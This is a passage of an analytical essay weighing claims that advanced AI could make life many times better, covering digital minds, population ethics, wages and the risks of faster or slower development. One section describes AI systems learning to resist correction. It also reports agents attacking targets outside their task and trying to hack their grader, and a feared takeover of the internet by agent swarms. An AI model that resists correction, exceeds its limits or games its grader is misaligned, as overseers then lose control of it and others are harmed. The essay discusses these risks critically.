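Removing boredom is harder to evaluate. Shulman and Bostrom describe boredom and tolerance as limits on our pleasures, and think that engineers could weaken them in digital minds. But boredom also makes people learn things and meet each other. If a man watched the same film every day for a thousand years and loved it as much every time, he would never be bored, but many people would say that his life wasn't going well. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom separates the feeling of boredom, which he thinks technology could remove, from the question of whether a life is actually interesting. This distinction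 won't matter to people who think that only feelings matter, but everyone else will put some limit on how much bliss can add to a life.

Purpose raises a similar problem. *Deep Utopia* describes a hypothetical world where technology makes nearly all effort unnecessary, including effort outside paid work. You wouldn't need to exercise if a pill kept you fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into your brain. A robot might be better than parents at looking after their children.

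A classic study of people without work is discouraging. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. Although the villagers had far more free time than before and the library had stopped charging, they borrowed about half as many books. But they were also poor and worried, so we can't tell how they would have spent their time if they had been rich and safe.

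Amodei thinks people can find meaning without being useful. Very few people are the best in the world at anything, and the rest don't seem to mind much. He enjoys getting faster at cycling up a mountain even though other people are much faster. Chess supports his view, since millions of people still play it decades after computers began beating the best humans.

But chess was always a game, whereas a nurse cares whether the patient recovers and may not want to spend her life on a hobby that resembles nursing. Bostrom answers that people could give themselves artificial goals, and that some real ones would remain, such as keeping a promise or being with a friend who wants your company and nobody else's. That sounds like enough for a good life, but not enough to make life a thousand times better than one in which people need you.

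### Whether it would still be you

In 1998 Vinge said he could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand. He thought he would have to become "something much, much greater" to live for a million or a billion. He had explained in his 1993 essay that a mind that never grew would end up repeating itself like a loop of tape, but he had also wondered how much fellow feeling the greater mind could have for the person it once was.

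A benefit has to go to somebody, so if technology gradually turned you into a being that shared none of your memories, friendships or interests, its happiness might benefit you no more than a stranger's would. Shulman and Bostrom warn that very large changes to a human mind would risk destroying personal identity or other things we value about ourselves.

A common reply is that people already change completely without dying. A woman of 80 may have little in common with the girl she was at 8, but each year of her life is closely connected to the next. Some philosophers think this chain is enough to make her the same person. Others think her future matters less to her now if the connections are weak.

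The second view limits the value of a very long life. Suppose your reason to care about your future self halves every 40 years. Then even an infinite life is worth only twice as much to you as the next 40 years of it. If it halves every thousand years, an infinite life is worth about 37 times as much as the next 40 years. On this view, living forever could make your life a thousand times better only if you stayed much the same for tens of thousands of years. Vinge thought that a mind that changed so little would get stuck in a loop.

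The chapter on Kurzweil describes his hope that AI will one day re-create his father, who died in 1970, from DNA, 50 boxes of his father's belongings, and the memories of people who knew him. Kurzweil accepts that philosophers could deny that the result was his father, but argues that it would be more like his father than his father would be if he were still alive. The re-creation might comfort Kurzweil, and might have a good life of its own. But it's hard to see how it could be good for the man who died in 1970 unless it was him, and resembling him isn't enough to make it him, because then two copies would both be Kurzweil's father.

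### Minds that run on computers

A copy of a person might be a new mind that can be happy, whether or not it is the same person. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI system could be conscious, and list several ways digital minds could get far more well-being than we do from the same resources.

The simplest way to create more life is to copy digital minds. Making another human takes nine months and then many years of care, while a computer can copy a program almost at once. Digital minds could also need less energy than humans. In one of the paper's examples, the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

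Computer chips switch millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could also run at least thousands of times faster than ours. A mind that ran a thousand times faster would experience a thousand years of life in one calendar year. But we shouldn't simply multiply this by the 120. Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice as much hardware, so speed mostly fits the same amount of life into less time.

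Speed still matters to the benefit claim because it could help individuals. If people could move their minds into computers and remain themselves, each might get thousands of extra years of experience without waiting thousands of years. Amodei thinks such "uploading" is almost certainly possible in principle, but probably not within ten years of powerful AI.

It isn't clear that fast experience counts for more, though. Mogensen argues in *Welfare and felt duration* that no known account of subjective time makes it plausible that subjective time affects how good or bad an experience is for someone. If clock time is what matters, a pleasant subjective hour that a computer runs in 3.6 seconds is worth only 3.6 seconds of pleasure.

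It is also easy to produce huge totals of "well-being" by choosing a convenient definition. On one theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers could build a mind that wants only for at least fourteen stars to exist. It would have everything it wanted from the moment somebody switched it on. They note, however, that some versions of the theory exclude unreasonable desires.

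### Why the biggest numbers count lives

Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) contains some of the largest figures anyone has calculated for the value of the future. He takes the group of galaxies around our own to contain about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. He assumes that an advanced civilisation could use each star to power 10<sup>42</sup> computing operations a second, and that a human mind needs about 10<sup>17</sup>. Then:

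10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup>

That is the number of human-like minds that could exist at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling those galaxies means about 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives. If there are no digital minds and ten billion ordinary people live around each star, the loss is still 10<sup>23</sup> lives.

There are about 8 billion people now, so 10<sup>38</sup> minds would be an increase of about 28 orders of magnitude. Bostrom assumes that these minds would have experiences much like ours, so the entire increase comes from the number of lives, not their quality.

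The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, had already noticed this difference. It is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives, but easy to imagine millions of times as many people. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for not clearly distinguishing better lives from more lives. They define a "super-beneficiary" as an individual extremely good at turning resources into well-being, but their first reason for expecting such beings is that digital minds could greatly outnumber us, which would not make any one mind better off.

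The same confusion would make the benefit claim much too easy to prove. Running a thousand happy programs in a data centre would count as making human life a thousand times better, even if people's lives stayed the same, and that isn't what you would expect someone making the claim to mean.

### Whether new lives count as a benefit

Philosophers disagree about whether creating a happy person does any good. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and people who never exist don't miss anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this position by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains a greater sum of well-being, so an extra happy life makes the world better, just as an equal improvement to an existing life would.

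According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a companion post on the forum, we should probably create digital minds if adding happy people is good. If it isn't, whether we should create them depends on whether they would benefit those who already exist.

Both positions have uncomfortable consequences. Parfit showed that the total view leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people with superb lives. If 10<sup>38</sup> people could live, each life would need to be only very slightly worth living for the total to outweigh everyone alive today.

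But if new lives never count, it would seem fine to create a child who will suffer terribly, which almost nobody believes. Most people who share Narveson's view therefore say we have reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. That fits many people's intuitions, but it is hard to explain why suffering should count when happiness doesn't.

The choice between these views can reverse a conclusion about AI. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that on the total view, cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In his 2026 paper, which counts only people who already exist, a delay of even a few decades is very harmful because most of them would die before it ended.

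The routes therefore lead to very different numbers, and the largest ones depend on the most disputed assumptions.

| Route | Largest factor claimed or calculated | Source | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower ageing | 2 | Amodei | AI fits a century of biology into a decade, and lifespan doubles again |
| No ageing, with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old | 35 | Bostrom | Years in the distant future count as much as the next few |
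| No ageing, with the death rate of a ten-year-old | About 90 | Calculated from Arias and colleagues | The risk never rises again, even through war or disaster |
| Faster thinking | Thousands, perhaps millions | Shulman and Bostrom | Digital minds are conscious, people can become them, and felt time is what counts |
| More intense experience | 10<sup>18</sup>, if we take a metaphor literally | Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* | Such states are possible, and the person who enjoys them is still you |
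| More minds | 10<sup>28</sup> | Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* | Computers can be conscious, civilisation spreads to other galaxies, and new lives count as a benefit |

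## Whether people would receive the benefits

The argument's fourth premise is that people receive the gains from advanced AI. People who die before very long or blissful lives become available, or who can't afford them, would not benefit. The premise could fail if humans lose control of the machines, if a few people control them and everyone else depends on their goodwill, or if the machines' owners collect nearly all the income while wages fall.

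### Losing control of the machines

Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may learn to pursue the score, or something else that went along with a high score in training, instead of what they wanted. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off or changes its goal, so a capable system would have a reason to resist correction. AI safety researchers call this idea instrumental convergence.

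The July attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that training can go wrong in this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack into the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet. The agents clearly ignored their limits, but they did little damage. There is no sign that they wanted power for its own sake, though a system can do enormous harm without wanting power.

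Amodei is sceptical of predictions of doom that rest on instrumental convergence, because "clean-sounding stories" about AI often turn out to be wrong. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that if Amodei's experience gives him reasons to expect a better outcome, he should explain them. That is a fair request, but we also can't use instrumental convergence to determine whether the chance of disaster is 1 percent or 90 percent.

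### Control by a few people

A dictator today needs soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. If AI did their work, a small group could rule without them, and everyone else would have little left to bargain with. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's January warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether our social and political systems are ready.

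The best historical evidence is indirect. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and the political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that it matters a lot who holds power when new wealth arrives.

Attempts to keep AI under control could also concentrate power. Bostrom warns that a government ban with an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military, where there is less democratic oversight and a greater risk of a coup. A worldwide ban might avoid this, but the system enforcing it could become totalitarian.

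### Why wages can fall

Machines have usually raised wages in the long run because they made workers more productive. A builder with a digger can move far more earth than one with a shovel. But a machine that can do everything a builder does competes with builders for the same work. If an AI worker cost $15,000 a year, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, employers would have little reason to pay a human more than that for the same job.

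A standard textbook formula shows how this could make the economy larger and workers poorer:

output = K<sup>1/3</sup> × N<sup>2/3</sup>

K is the amount of capital, such as buildings and equipment, and N is the number of workers, human or artificial. Employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output. Suppose AI workers increase N a thousandfold while the number of humans stays the same.

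| | Output | Human wage | Share of output that goes to human wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 67 percent |
| 1,000 times the workers, same capital | 100 | 0.1 | 0.07 percent |
| 1,000 times the workers and the capital | 1,000 | 1 | 0.07 percent |

In the second row, the economy is a hundred times as large, but each human earns a tenth as much as before because there are far too many workers for the available buildings and equipment. If investment catches up, wages only return to today's level.

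Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) study the race between automation and investment in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. If there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, wages may rise for ever. If AI eventually does every task, wages collapse, and they can fall before then if automation outpaces investment. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) finds that wages eventually settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Wages needn't fall to zero, but labour's share of output falls to zero.

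These results come from models, and no economy has yet had machines that can do everything. But wages have grown much more slowly than output before. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12 percent. Wages later caught up, but many people's working lives had ended by then.

### A small share of a very large output

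People can own machines and vote for taxes, so they can get richer even if their labour becomes almost worthless. In the second row of the table, workers lose 90 percent of their wages, a loss equal to 0.6 of the old output. The new output is 100 times the old output, so a tax of 0.6 percent would replace everything they lost. In the third row, a tax of 1 percent would pay everyone ten times today's average income. These figures are somewhat too optimistic because much of the output would be new machines rather than things people can consume, but there would still be plenty to share.

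Whether the benefits would be shared is a political question, and there are several proposals for sharing them. A universal basic income would give everyone a regular payment whether or not they worked. In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman suggested a national fund financed by yearly taxes of 2.5 percent on the value of large companies, paid in shares, and on the value of private land. He estimated that within a decade it could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year. Alaska already has a small version of this idea, a state fund built on oil revenue that has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982.

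National funds do nothing for people in countries without AI companies. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which companies would promise to give away part of any profits above, say, 1 percent of world output. A company may readily promise a share of profits it doesn't expect to make, but the promise could be hard to enforce once the company was that powerful. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel favour heavy taxes on capital in their 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They think governments would have to coordinate these taxes, because owners can move capital to wherever taxes are lowest.

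Clark said at the IMF that many of the benefits of AI will come from science, and that sharing them will take foresight and restraint. Scientific benefits may be easier to share than income. Once somebody finds a cure, others can often copy it cheaply, as happened with antibiotics, although patents can keep the price high for years. A person who owned no shares in AI companies could still gain a great deal from a cheap pill that prevented dementia.

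### Goods that stay scarce

Some goods stay scarce however much an economy produces. Only so many homes can overlook Central Park, and only one person can be the most admired violinist. The economist Fred Hirsch called these "positional goods" in 1976, because people value having more or better than others. If everyone became a thousand times richer, they would bid up the price of the homes, and the same number of people would live in them.

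Suppose people always spend 30 percent of their income on things in fixed supply, such as good locations. If everything else becomes a thousand times more plentiful, the overall gain is 1,000<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 126-fold. At 50 percent, the gain is about 32-fold. Technology can ease this limit a little. Faster transport makes more places convenient, and people can compete for status in many different hobbies, although anyone who rises in rank always moves somebody else down.

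Rising prices for scarce goods could harm people who live on wages alone. Food and gadgets might become almost free while AI companies and their owners outbid everyone else for land, so that a person with ten times as many possessions couldn't afford a home near their family. A land tax like Altman's would help because the money would go back to the people who had lost out, and taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it.

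### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asks what chance of human extinction it would be reasonable to accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, he supposes that people can run an advanced AI for as many years as they like. Each year raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, a figure he says is made up. When people switch the AI off, both the growth and the danger end.

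Another year of AI is worth having if the extra consumption is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. That holds as long as:

value of a year of life / yearly consumption < growth rate / yearly risk = 10

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly 6 times the average consumption there of about $40,000. At that ratio, it makes sense to switch the AI on. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to extra consumption, and the ratio eventually reaches 10.

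With logarithmic utility this takes 40 years, because the ratio rises by only 1 each time consumption grows about 2.7-fold, and consumption has to grow 55-fold. The chance of surviving all 40 years is 67 percent, so under this assumption a one in three risk of extinction is acceptable.

The answer is very different if utility has an upper bound, as with the −1/c function. The ratio then reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent. People should switch the AI off after four and a half years, by which point they will have accepted a 4 percent risk. With an even more curved function, they should accept a risk of only 2 percent.

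A small change in the danger matters just as much. If the AI has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone each year instead of 1 percent, the limit falls from 10 to 5. Americans are already above that, so they should never switch it on, even with logarithmic utility. People in poorer countries value their lives at fewer years of consumption, so they might reasonably take a gamble that Americans should refuse.

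Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. If people survive it, they get either 10 percent growth forever or, in the extreme case, infinite consumption immediately. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking when the alternative is 2 percent growth without AI.

| Utility | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, and life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 |
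|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| Bounded (−1/c) | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| Bounded, more curved | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

If utility is bounded, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only a few percent. This weakens the argument that the size of the future economy justifies a dangerous AI race.

Longer lives justify much more risk because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, after allowing for births, on top of the risk of dying. With a yearly death risk of 1 percent, the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of life. If AI halves the death risk, the future is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Going from 50 to 67 years justifies up to a 25 percent chance of losing everything, and the extra growth raises that limit slightly.

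Jones also tries giving much more weight to future generations. Without longer lives, the extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy more of what we care about. With longer lives, it rises to 91 percent, because Jones adds up everyone's welfare and the population grows faster forever if fewer people die while birth rates stay the same. Someone who doesn't count extra people as a benefit has no reason to accept that figure.

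Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, adds to Jones's analysis the option of making AI safer before using it, and ordinary growth of 2 percent a year when the AI is off. Ordinary growth weakens the case for taking risks, since people who don't run the AI still get richer. In one example, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. A six-month pause that makes the AI slightly safer raises the value of the future by up to 3.27 percent if extra wealth stays valuable. In most other cases the pause lowers that value, but by much less.

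### Deaths from delay

Bostrom's 2026 paper gives the strongest argument for haste, which is that about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

Bostrom's 97 percent limit on acceptable risk comes from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it. But we could also build it later, when it might be safer, so he works out how long people should wait if safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. The waiting times here are his, calculated with each future year worth 3 percent less than the one before. The last column follows from his equations.

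| Risk removed each year | Wait if the risk starts at 20 percent | Wait if it starts at 50 percent | Wait if it starts at 80 percent | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | never build | never build | 44 percent |
| 1 percent | none | 29 years | 76 years | 37 percent |
| 10 percent | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years | 15 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3 percent |

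Delaying the launch of advanced AI is worthwhile only while the delay reduces the risk enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, that means launching when there is still about a 15 percent chance that the AI will kill everyone.

These waits are probably too short, because Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year. That rate gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. About a third as many people would therefore die during a short delay as he assumes.

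Bostrom finds that if life after superintelligence were twice as good, it would be worth delaying superintelligence for somewhat less time, but that making life 1,000 or 10,000 times better would change little beyond that. Once the future looks good enough, only the chance of living to see it matters. So even someone who fully accepts that AI would improve life by many orders of magnitude has no reason to cut short safety work that substantially improves that chance.

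He also thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. He advises developing the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He admits that the best timing differs between people, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and should want it sooner than healthy young people, who can wait.

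### The replies to Bostrom

Haggstrom has three main complaints. Bostrom counts only people alive now, although his own earlier work made future generations central to the subject. Bostrom also counts years and quality of life instead of what people want, and most people would be appalled by the trade. Finally, he doesn't mention consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

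Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any policy, but he ends with practical advice. The objection about consent is harder to answer, because patients choose risky surgery for themselves, while a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people, most of whom it hadn't asked.

The calculation also doesn't account for how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom says that "risk" can mean the expected fraction of people who die. Under that definition, killing 97 percent of humanity to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each has the same value as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives that long, even though nearly everybody would call the first plan mass murder.

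The case for building superintelligence quickly would weaken if medicine could slow ageing without it. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years if we became confident that age-related decline would soon drop by 90 percent. He doesn't estimate how likely such a drop is, but a less capable AI system that worked only on biology might be enough to achieve it.

People who count future lives, as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*, would accept a very long delay in developing advanced AI to make extinction less likely. People who don't count future lives could disagree about the delay even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

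### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to slow down. He had come to think that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He still expected enormous benefits, writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and create "a world of abundance and empowerment". He also knows that people can die because of delay, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

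Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman agreed, and Amodei's company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might gain from looking responsible, but it would also lose money if a real slowdown happened.

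Amodei's two views are compatible. If AI would otherwise have prevented every death, a one-year delay would result in about 62 million deaths, or roughly 0.76 percent of everyone alive. A delay that cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points would therefore prevent more deaths among people alive today than it caused. The actual death toll from a delay would be lower, since new drugs need trials and some deaths have nothing to do with disease.

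In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster from building AI isn't fixed and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He wants laws that include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the runaway process that the benefit claim usually relies on. But he calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

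Critics who take the danger more seriously want Amodei to go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

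If "many years" means ten, up to about 620 million people could die because of the delay. If we count only people alive today, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by nearly eight percentage points to be worth it. A reduction that large is plausible if the risk is 30 percent, as some researchers believe, but impossible if the risk is 5 percent.
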